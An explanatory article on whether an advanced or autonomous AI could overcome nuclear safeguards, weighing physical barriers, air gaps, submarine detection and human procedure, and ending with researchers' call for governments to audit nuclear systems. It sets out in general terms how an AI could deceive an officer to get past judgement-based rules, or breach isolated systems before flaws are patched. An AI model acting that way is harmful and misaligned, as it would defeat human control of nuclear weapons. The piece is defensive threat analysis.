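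The argument that a superintelligent AI could reach nuclear weapons is circular if "superintelligent" means able to overcome any obstacle. Goldstein and Salib warn against assuming godlike AI, but they think underestimating what AI could change is an even more common mistake. To be useful, the argument has to specify which barrier the AI would defeat and how, and nobody has publicly done that for nuclear weapons.

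### Limits that intelligence cannot remove

The opposite argument is that physics and human procedure limit any attacker, however clever. Some of these limits are real. For example, radar can't find a submarine deep under water because seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation. According to Winter-Levy, the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that some problems in a disarming strike may even be computationally intractable, meaning no computer could solve them in a usable time. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

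People can easily mistake an engineering problem for a law of physics, however. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines. Seawater was as opaque then as it is now, but the Navy exploited the submarines' noise and the narrow gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain that they had to pass through to reach the open Atlantic. An air gap is similar, because a signal cannot travel through a missing cable but a technician can still connect an infected laptop to the isolated system.

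Procedure is a less reliable limit than physics because people can skip it, as the crews at Minot did in 2007. How well it would hold against a very persuasive AI depends on what it requires people to do. An AI without human helpers can't satisfy a rule that two people must turn keys in the same room, but it could get past a rule that relies on an officer's judgement by deceiving the officer. Much of nuclear procedure combines both kinds of rule, so it is misleading to treat a "human in the loop" as one kind of safeguard.

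Winter-Levy thinks the critical question is whether AI improves faster than nuclear states can adapt, which could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability". He expects attackers to adapt slowly too, because armed forces take a long time to test new technology and work it into their plans. That is less reassuring if the attacker is an AI agent acting on its own, with no bureaucracy to wait for. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend that governments check their nuclear systems now for weaknesses that AI could exploit.

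This is more urgent for software than for physical barriers, because isolation delays software fixes. An AI that learned of a new flaw could look for a way into an isolated computer until the fix was installed. A sudden advance in AI would not reduce the rock above command bunkers, some of which lie about 700 metres underground.
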